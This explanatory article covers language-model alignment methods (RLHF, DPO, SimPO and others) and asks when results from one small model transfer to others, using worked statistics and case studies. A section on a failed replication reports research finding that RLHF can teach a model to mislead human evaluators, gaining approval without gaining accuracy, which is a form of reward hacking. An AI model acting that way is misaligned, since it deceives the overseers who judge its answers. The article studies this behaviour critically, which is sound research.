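# How far alignment results depend on the base model, and when a study can fix one small model

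## How a language model is aligned, and why studies use one small model

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Aligning it means training it further so that its answers fit what people want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and many later experiments measure some part of that. Most of these experiments train one or a few small models that anyone can download. Readers then apply the findings to models that are larger, newer or built differently. Whether the findings hold for those models depends on how the training works and how the models differ.

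### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining comes first. The network's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that determine its output, and they start at random values. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the network, and after each batch an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. This stage takes most of the time and money. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and that 47 of those days passed before any alignment training began.

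Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. Ouyang and colleagues note that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap by training the model further on examples of good answers written by people, with the same next-token loss. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3.

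Writing good answers is slow work, and comparing two answers is easier. So the contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, on the rankings. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to human choices:

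P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. When one answer's reward is higher by 2, its probability is 88%. If y_w is the answer that the person preferred and y_l is the other, the reward model's loss on that pair is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which shrinks as the preferred answer's reward increases relative to the other's.

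Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this produces answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference, the aim is to maximise the average, over prompts and the model's own answers, of

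r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The training had a large effect on InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

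### The DPO loss

This pipeline needs several networks at once and a lot of sampling. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training (the training that follows pretraining), Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were still struggling to reproduce it, and that most "aligned" open models had gone through only SFT. That month, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to optimise the same KL-penalised objective with a single loss on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. The method, DPO, takes four steps to derive.

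First, find the model that maximises the objective. For a given prompt, maximising it is the same as minimising the average of log π(y|x) − log( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) ). Divide the second quantity by its sum over all possible answers, Z(x), and it becomes a probability distribution. The expression is then a KL divergence plus a constant, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best model is

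π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because the number of possible answers is astronomical. The second step gets around this by solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Third, put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, both answers share the same prompt, and the Z(x) terms cancel. Fourth, put the model in training where π_best stood and take the negative logarithm:

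DPO loss = −log σ( β · ( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) )

Here is one pair with invented numbers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so values in the tens are normal.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −42 | −40 |
| Log-probability after some training | −40 | −43 |
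| Difference (the log-ratio) | +2 | −3 |

The gap between the log-ratios is 5. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the loss is about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are zero for every pair on every model, so the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Lambert warns that training can therefore lower the loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Suppose training had moved the two log-probabilities to −45 and −48. The log-ratios would be −3 and −8, so the gap would again be 5 and the loss would be identical, but the preferred answer would be about twenty times less likely than before training.

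The starting model also appears in the formula as the reference, whose probabilities are reweighted to give the best model. Two different starting models therefore have different optima, even with the same reward and the same β. A DPO result is always about both the procedure (the loss, the data and the settings) and the model it was applied to.

Variants followed quickly. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 post-training algorithms into one code base. The names that recur most in comparisons are these:

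- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT; it keeps each update small and uses an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops that extra network and scores each answer against others that the model sampled for the same prompt.
- IPO (identity preference optimization) swaps DPO's logistic loss for a squared one, which pulls the gap between the log-ratios towards a fixed target where DPO would keep widening it.
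- SimPO (simple preference optimization) does without the reference model, divides each log-probability by the answer's length and adds a target margin between the two answers.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), often mentioned with these methods, is a way to save memory when training with any of them. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside.

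### What differs between two models

The open models Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B differ in both family and scale. A family is a developer's line of models that share a design and much of their training data. Olmo 3 7B has 7 billion parameters, while Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, has 27 billion.

Their architectures, or network designs, also differ. Olmo 3 is a dense transformer, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters in its layers. Transformers are characterized by attention layers, in which the computation for each token can draw directly on earlier tokens. The computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models and other linear recurrent networks instead keep a state of fixed size and update it at each token. This takes much less computation on long texts, but a fixed state loses detail,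 and such networks have difficulty copying or recalling exact passages. Qwen3.8-27B is a hybrid of the two designs. Qwen lists 64 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer.

A mixture-of-experts model, the other common design, contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. The same Qwen generation includes one, Qwen3.8 Flash Next. Vultr, a cloud provider, describes it as a 125-billion-parameter model that activates 6 billion parameters at a time and uses 11 of its 512 experts for each token. The "size" of such a model can mean its total or active parameter count, so a study that reports only one describes its size incompletely.

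The last difference is the starting checkpoint, the saved state from which a study's own training begins. Ai2 has released Olmo 3 at every stage, from partly pretrained through base, SFT and DPO to the final model. The 27B model on Qwen's download page has already been post-trained. A DPO experiment on the Olmo base model therefore measures what DPO does to a text predictor, while the same experiment on the Qwen model measures what DPO adds to whatever post-training Qwen has already done.

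If a method worked on Olmo 3 7B and failed on Qwen3.8-27B, any of these differences could be the reason. Some pairs of models are closer. Olmo 3 also comes in a 32-billion-parameter size with the same basic design and nearly the same data, so comparing the two sizes comes close to isolating the effect of scale. To study the effect of architecture, Olmo 3 7B can be compared with Olmo Hybrid 7B. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and otherwise kept the training as close to the original as they could. Few pairs match this well, and most alignment studies do not use a pair at all.

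### Why studies settle on one small model

The typical academic study uses one model of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the obvious reason is money. On an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre GPU, one of Li's DPO runs took 20 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters and about six hours at 7 billion. The larger model also needed LoRA, because ordinary training uses around 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. At 7 billion parameters that is 112 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80.

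A single run is weak evidence, though, because the result depends on the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Li's DPO scores at 1.5 billion parameters had a standard deviation of about two percentage points across five seeds, so a one-point win on one seed doesn't show that a method is better. Results also depend on the training settings, and a learning rate that works well with one loss may work very badly with another. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training is underdeveloped, so they have to search for good settings by experiment for each base model. Comparing five methods at four learning rates with three seeds takes 60 runs. That is 20 GPU-hours at 20 minutes per run, or 360 at six hours per run, and all the runs have to be repeated for a second base model.

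Li's whole study took roughly 240 runs and 235 GPU-hours, or about $705 at $3 an hour. At that price, plenty of groups could afford a second or third model. But Li trained on short school-maths problems, mostly with losses that need no sampling. Reinforcement learning at 1.5 billion parameters took 2.8 GPU-hours a run, more than eight times as much as DPO. Long answers and large models raise the cost much faster. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting for one stage took nearly 37,000 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at the $2 an hour they assume. Ai2 worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the large one.

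Access also limits the choice of model. A researcher who wants to change the loss function needs the weights, which rules out the leading commercial models. One who wants to start from a base model needs the developer to have released it, and Qwen 3 32B, for instance, came out without its base version. The model also can't be too small, because very small models have often scored no better than chance on maths and multiple-choice tests, and no procedure can show an effect on such a test. The minimum useful size is falling, however. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026, a model of 275 million parameters now answers multiple-choice questions well above chance.

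Reusing a familiar model also lets a group compare its results with at least some earlier ones. Li complains that papers can't be compared because each new algorithm is tested on different base models, data and benchmarks. Within a single study, starting every run from the same checkpoint means that differences in outcome come from the procedure or from chance. Developers now build models for this use. Ai2 made Olmicro, a suite of five base models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, after researchers asked for small open models that run on modest hardware. It includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, partly so that researchers can compare training methods from the same starting point.

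So a careful study may run hundreds of experiments, with proper seeds and tuning, and start them all from the same weights. This leaves open how far its results apply to a different model.

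## What it means for an alignment result to transfer

A result transfers to a second model if the same procedure produces the same finding on that model. What counts as the same finding depends on the claim. A study may claim that an effect can occur, that it has a certain direction or size, that one method beats another, or that a certain mechanism produces the effect. Many papers make several of these claims, and some can hold on a second model while others fail.

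### Five kinds of claim

An experiment on toxic text contains examples of all five. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four pretrained models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. They gave each model 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 1. They compared DPO with two interventions on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Steering subtracts a direction associated with toxicity from the activations. Patching sets chosen neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO.

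| Toxicity score (lower is better) | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Steering | 0.310 | 0.260 | 0.350 | 0.335 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Patching four groups of neurons | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |

The claim that an effect can occur needs the least agreement between models. Showing the effect in one model is enough to establish the claim. A second model with the same effect extends the claim, which still holds if other models don't show the effect. Such a claim can matter a lot in safety research. If even one model learned to deceive its evaluators under ordinary training, developers would know to test for that.

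A claim about direction transfers if the effect has the same sign on every model the claim covers. DPO lowered toxicity on all four models here, so the direction held. A claim about size transfers only if the effect is also the same size on every model, within a stated tolerance. The reduction was 0.335 on GPT-2 and 0.243 on Gemma, so a prediction for Gemma based on GPT-2 alone would have been 38% too high. In political science, *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson, 2025) formally defines the standard for size as exact external validity and the standard for direction as sign-congruent external validity. Exact external validity implies sign-congruent external validity, but the reverse does not hold, because an effect can have the same sign in every setting while its size varies.

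"Method A beats method B" is a claim about the sign of the difference between two effects, so it can hold on a second model where both methods work much less well, or fail on one where both still work. DPO beat steering on all four models, though by only 0.015 on Gemma. Patching beat DPO on GPT-2 and Mistral but lost to it on Gemma and Llama, even though both methods lowered toxicity on every model. Patching isn't a practical alternative to DPO, since it needs the activations of a model that has already had DPO. Rankings also depend on tuning. Yang and colleagues chose a steering strength that preserved text quality, and stronger steering lowered toxicity further but made the text worse.

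A claim about mechanism transfers if the same internal change accounts for the effect in the second model. This is separate from the size of the effect, because the same mechanism can have a large effect in one network and a small effect in another, and different mechanisms can have equal effects. Earlier work on GPT-2 had attributed DPO's reduction in toxicity mainly to a few "toxic neurons" that DPO makes less active. Yang and colleagues patched the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity, which reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction on GPT-2, 16.5% on Mistral, 3% on Llama and 2.5% on Gemma. DPO therefore reduced toxicity in all four models, but the proposed mechanism didn't transfer, and even on GPT-2 it explained less than a quarter of the reduction.

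Their own explanation involves four groups of neurons. Patching all four reproduces between 85% and 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, which is much better agreement. But the four groups make up more than half of the neurons in the layers they studied, and they included a neuron if DPO had moved its output away from toxicity. An explanation this broad transfers more easily than one that names 256 neurons.

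### Separating the procedure from the model

A simple equation helps to keep these claims apart. For any procedure run on any model,

score = average + procedure effect + model effect + interaction + noise

The average covers all the procedures and models in the comparison. The procedure effect is how far a procedure's average score across models lies above or below that overall average, and the model effect is the same difference for a model's average score across procedures. The interaction is what remains of the score for a particular pairing after subtracting the overall average, both effects and noise. Here are invented scores on a 100-point safety test for four models, each trained once with SFT alone and once with SFT followed by DPO.

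| Model | SFT alone | SFT then DPO | Effect of adding DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| B | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| C | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| D | 70 | 67 | −3 |

The four scores for A and C average 63.5. The two DPO scores average 67, so the procedure effect of DPO is +3.5. Model A's scores average 55, so its model effect is −8.5. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 58.5, but A scored 60 with DPO. If we ignore noise, the 1.5-point difference is the interaction. The same sum for C is 1.5 points too high. For A and B, the sums match the scores exactly, so that pair shows no interaction.

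Subtracting one of a model's scores from the other removes the average and the model effect, leaving only the procedure effects, the interaction and the noise. To show an interaction, a study therefore has to compare the models' gains. Better scores on larger models are no evidence of interaction, because the model effect alone can produce them. Suppose B is the larger model and scores 20 points more than A both before and after DPO. DPO added 10 points to each, so it worked equally well on both, though a chart of only the final scores might suggest that it works better on larger models.

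Medical statisticians distinguish two ways in which gains can differ. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* uses the term "quantitative interaction" when a treatment helps both groups to different degrees, as DPO does with A and C. Its example is tamoxifen, which helps against early breast cancer with or without oestrogen receptors, but helps more when the receptors are present. The interaction is "qualitative" when the treatment helps one group and does nothing for the other or harms it, as with A and D. Averages are of little use in that case. DPO's average effect on A and D is +3.5 points, which doesn't describe its effect on either.

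Noise makes interactions hard to detect. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of 7 language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, leaves the three-way interaction out of its statistical model because, with only one observation for each combination, it could not be distinguished from noise. An alignment study with one run per model and procedure has the same problem. If every score in the invented table had a standard deviation of about two points, as Li's DPO scores do, the difference between two models' gains would have a standard deviation of about four points, because it involves four scores. The 6-point gap between A and C would then be weak evidence of an interaction.

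With enough data, a study can estimate the terms separately. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) does this for the transfer of maths ability between languages. Its statistical model has one term for each model's general strength and another for each pairing of model and language, and it uses the second to measure how much transfer varies. Alignment researchers could do the same with procedures in place of languages.

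The equation also assumes that every model got the same procedure. Slough and Tyson call two studies harmonised when they make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way, and they add that the designs need only play the same role in each setting, not be identical. In alignment work, "the same procedure" could mean using the same learning rate on every model or running the same search for a good one on each. Ettinger and colleagues have to repeat that search for each base model, so the two readings can easily lead to different conclusions. A method that fails on a second model with a copied learning rate may work there after tuning. The failure is a real interaction, but it may be due more to the learning rate than to the method.

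### The verdict depends on the measure

Suppose that a procedure raises one model's score from 50 to 55 out of 100 and another's from 90 to 92. The second model had only 10 points left to gain. This distance to the best possible score is its headroom, and a common way to allow for it is to divide the gain by it:

share of headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

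| Measure of the effect | From 50 to 55 | From 90 to 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 5 | 2 |
| Rise relative to the starting score | 10% | 2.2% |
| Share of headroom closed | 10% | 20% |
| Factor by which the odds of success rise | 1.22 | 1.28 |

The procedure helped the first model more by the top two measures and the second model more by the bottom two. All four measures correctly describe the same scores.

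Some disagreement between the additive and multiplicative scales is unavoidable. If a procedure adds d points to the scores of two models that start at a and b, it multiplies those scores by 1 + d/a and 1 + d/b, which are equal only if the models started with the same score or the procedure had no effect. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, give epidemiologists the general rule that when the treatment and the grouping variable both affect the outcome, the treatment's effect must differ between groups on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Two models rarely start with the same score, so the claim that an effect doesn't depend on the model is incomplete without a scale.

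The difference can be very large in real data. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses a treatment for high blood pressure in two groups of patients. Over five years, about 20% of untreated patients in the higher-risk group had a stroke, against 1.5% in the lower-risk group. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, but the absolute reduction was thirteen times larger in the higher-risk group, at 8 percentage points against 0.6 percentage points.

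The same arithmetic applies to an alignment result if we count harmful answers instead of strokes. The share of headroom closed is one minus the ratio of failures after training to failures before it, so a procedure with these numbers closes 40% of the headroom on both models. The procedure transfers perfectly when measured by headroom closed, but appears to hardly work on the safer model when measured in percentage points. Ratios also depend on which outcome is counted. The proportion of patients without a stroke rose by a factor of 1.10 in the higher-risk group and 1.01 in the lower-risk group, even though the ratio for strokes was the same in both.

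Dividing by headroom, however, magnifies noise near the ceiling. A chance fluctuation of two points is 4% of the headroom for a model that starts at 50, but 20% for one that starts at 90, which is as large as the whole effect in the table above. The same caution applies to benchmarks that normalise scores by headroom, such as EMERGE, which measures emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow task).

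Some interactions survive any change of scale, while others, called removable, appear or vanish when the scale is stretched. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revives a point that the psychologist Geoff Loftus made in 1978. Over 100 kilometres, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are equal when measured in speed but not in time, and both measures are valid. In the invented table, A gained 10 points and C gained 4, and a scale that stretches the upper range enough would make the two gains equal. No scale can do this for A and D, because any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher will still show A improving and D getting worse. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether an interaction is removable.

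Claims about the direction of an effect or about which method wins don't depend on how a study scales its score, but claims about the effect's size do. (Switching to a different test can change any of these, since human raters and a toxicity classifier may disagree about which answers are better.) A study of size therefore needs a reason for its scale, preferably one chosen before the results are in. Points are the natural choice for measuring how many more users will get a safe answer, while headroom suits the question of what fraction of the remaining failures a procedure removes.

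### A failed replication that changed the model

This matters when a result fails to replicate, as in a recent dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that produced InstructGPT. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They then trained it with PPO against a reward model built from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. Human evaluators, who had three minutes per question, approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after PPO, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after PPO, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Results were similar with a second reward model and on a programming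 task with a different 7-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues concluded that a standard RLHF pipeline can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the code for the story questions with the general reward model. They got the same training curves, with rising reward and slightly falling accuracy, but found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's judgement, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Wen and colleagues replied that limiting the reward model's information was deliberate, because human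 evaluators also work with limited information, though their paper hadn't mentioned this.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can handle at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle 128,000. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering instead of answering first, and retuned the learning rate and KL penalty for the new model. In a further run, they kept the new model, prompts and settings but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model that didn't see the story.

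| Model | Story | Prompts and settings | Accuracy during PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Shortened | Original | Falls slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shortened | New | Stays close to chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | New | Rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom two rows differ only in access to the story, so the large difference between their results is due to that access. With the story available, PPO trained the model to answer correctly. Both rows use the same model, so this comparison doesn't measure differences between models.

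The top two rows involve two models, but the prompts and settings changed as well, and any of these changes could explain why accuracy stopped falling. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts, partly because each run took eight A100 GPUs about three days. The original drop in accuracy was also small, from roughly 52% to 50% on a test where guessing gives 50%, so noise could have produced it.

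The result in the middle row also depends on how reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) is measured. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if reward goes up and accuracy goes down, and by that standard the effect had disappeared. But Wen and colleagues hypothesized that reward would improve a lot while accuracy would not, which is consistent with flat accuracy. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure whether the Llama 3.1 model had become better at misleading people, the outcome that made the original paper notable.

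Slough and Tyson split the gap between any two studies' results into noise, a difference due to the setting, and a difference due to the design. If the model is the setting, only the difference due to the setting concerns transfer between models. Isolating it requires two studies with the same design, but here the stories, prompts, training settings and outcome measure all changed along with the model. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, likewise treat populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts as separate dimensions along which a finding can fail to generalise. If several of these change at once, a failure can't be attributed to any one of them.

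The replication weakens the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, at least for the setup it examined, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. The narrower claim, that RLHF with these flaws can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, still rests on the original human study. Testing whether that effect depends on the model would require a new experiment that runs the same flawed setup on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with the same prompts, equally careful tuning, several seeds and human evaluators for both.

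## Whether the ranking of preference methods holds across model sizes

Papers that introduce a preference method usually rank it against others, and many of those rankings come from models of a single size. Such a ranking can change substantially on a larger model. In Li's study of post-training algorithms, the method that ranked last of five at 1.5 billion parameters ranked first at 7 billion.

### A reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

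The study used four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, so every run started from a model that Alibaba had already post-trained. All runs used the same code base, optimiser and learning rate, so in principle only the loss differed between methods. The task was GSM8K, a set of school-maths word problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. SFT trained on the reference solutions, and the preference methods trained on pairs of model-generated answers to the same problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model got right.

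| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

Nine of the ten pairs among the five methods change order between 1.5B and 7B. The exception is IPO and KTO, where IPO stays ahead. Li attributes this to scale and advises practitioners to compare methods at the size they will deploy. A version of GRPO did better than all five at 1.5B, with 58.0%, but it needed two GPUs per run and has no scores at 3B or 7B. It is therefore unknown whether reinforcement learning keeps its lead on the larger models.

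The 3B column looks odd. Before any training, the 3B model scored lower than the model a sixth of its size.

### Right answers in the wrong format

The reason is that these scores use strict matching, which counts an answer only if it comes in the expected format. Flexible matching extracts the number from whatever the model wrote, and under it the untrained 3B model scored 62.9% instead of 10.7%. The model could solve most of the problems but rarely gave the answer in the required format.

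Strict scores suggest that SFT and DPO helped the 3B model, but flexible scores suggest that all three methods, including SimPO, damaged it. In the run for which both scores exist, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0%, but the flexible score fell from 62.9% to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further, to 42.9% and 40.6% respectively.

The two kinds of matching nearly agree at 1.5B, but they part again at 7B. (The 1.5B scores below come from an earlier set of runs, so they differ slightly from those above.)

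| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible matching, SimPO no longer rises from last to first. It is the weakest of the four preference methods at both sizes, and at 7B it ranks fourth of the five methods, four points behind DPO. Six of the ten pairs of methods still change order between sizes. Four of those six involve SFT, which falls from first to last however the answers are marked.

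Li acknowledges that format drives much of the 7B result and suggests that SimPO may be freer to learn the required format because it has no reference model keeping it close to its original behaviour. SFT counts against this explanation, since it has no reference model either but had the worst formatting of the five methods at 7B, with a strict score 3.9 points below its flexible one. Flexible matching isn't a perfect measure of maths ability, since SimPO scored higher on strict matching than on flexible. Format can also matter in itself, such as when software has to read the answers. But a method that teaches a model to format its answers doesn't necessarily teach it maths, and might not rank first on a different task.

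Results on other tests also suggest that the training had narrow effects. At 1.5B, the GSM8K scores of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and the GRPO variant spanned 19.3 points. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems, the same five models all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the test gives no usable ranking. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' averages were within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

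### What the 7B scores can and cannot show

Li trained the three smaller models in full but used LoRA at 7B, so LoRA may have caused the reversal. To check, Li repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% without it, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. Li argues that because LoRA made so little difference at 3B, the change between 3B and 7B must come from scale. This is reasonable but incomplete, because nobody ran full fine-tuning at 7B. LoRA could matter at 7B but not at 3B, and strict matching had pushed every 3B score so low that a difference would be hard to see.

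The study also credits scale with raising DPO's score by 67.9 points between the 3B and 7B LoRA runs. But the untrained model's score rose by 65.1 points between the same two sizes, while DPO's gain over it grew only from 5.3 to 8.0 points. Nearly all of the 67.9-point rise therefore comes from the base model. The other two methods' gains changed more, with SFT's falling from 7.4 points to 0.6 and SimPO's going from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 10.0. Those two changes are the main evidence of an interaction between method and model size, although they rely on a 3B starting score that mostly measures formatting.

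Noise is another problem. After most of the runs had finished, Li discovered that the data shuffler had ignored the seed, so runs with different seeds had used the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. Li fixed the bug and repeated the five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each, and SimPO's score dropped from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. At 3B, each method had one or two working seeds. The 7B scores predate the fix, so their two seeds amount to one run.

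If 7B runs vary by about two points, as SimPO's did at 1.5B, SimPO's two-point strict lead over DPO could easily be luck, but its nine-point lead over SFT probably isn't.

### SimPO with DPO's settings

The SimPO runs have another weakness, in their settings. SimPO's loss is

−log σ( β · ( log π(y_w|x) / |y_w| − log π(y_l|x) / |y_l| ) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is the target margin. For an answer of 100 tokens, this per-token average is 100 times smaller than the sum that DPO uses, so SimPO needs a much larger β. *SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, recommends a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) lists search ranges of 2.5 to 10 for SimPO's β and 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO's.

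Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. The γ is within the recommended range, but the β is at least 20 times too small. Li used the same β for DPO, IPO and KTO.

In the gradient of the loss, each pair's influence on the update is proportional to a weight, σ(γ − β·m), where m is the gap between the two averages in the formula. This weight should be large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it already ranks the pair well.

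| Gap m between the average log-probabilities | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with β = 2.0, γ = 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Weight with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

With settings from the recommended range, the loss concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong, whereas with a β of 0.1 it treats all pairs almost alike. The gap m reaches the target margin when m = γ/β, which is 0.5 with the recommended settings and 5 with a β of 0.1. A gap of 5 is hardly achievable, because the typical token of the preferred answer would have to be about 150 times more probable than that of the rejected one. *ξ-DPO* (2026) likewise finds that SimPO's β acts as a filter on the training pairs, and adds that the effect of γ depends on how far apart the answers in the dataset are to begin with.

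The study tested SimPO with nearly all of this filtering switched off, which may be why SimPO did so badly at 1.5B. That doesn't explain why the same settings did well at 7B, but a ranking that includes an untuned method can change between models merely because the settings suit one model better.

### Twenty variants and five seeds

The study's other main result is that none of the DPO variants beat DPO. Li trained DPO and 19 alternatives at 1.5B with five seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8%, and the others ranged from 38.2% (SimPO) to 53.9% (ORPO, a method that combines SFT with a preference term). After correction for the 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

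That conclusion needs the study to have been able to detect small differences. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, or d = 0.8, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of single runs. The usual approximation for the number of runs that each method needs is

n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here 1.96 is the cutoff for a 5% rate of false positives, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. For d = 0.8, this gives about 25 runs per method. With five runs per method, the chance of detecting a difference of that size is about 20%. Correcting for 19 comparisons lowers the permitted rate of false positives from 5% to 0.26%, which raises the requirement to about 47 runs per method. With five runs and that correction, a difference must be about d = 3.4 to have an 80% chance of detection. DPO's scores had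 a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that is nearly 8 points.

ORPO's average was 4.1 points higher than DPO's, but the difference did not pass the test. A four-point improvement would be a good reason to switch methods, and this experiment could neither confirm it nor rule it out. The lack of a clear winner therefore does not show that the variants are equal.

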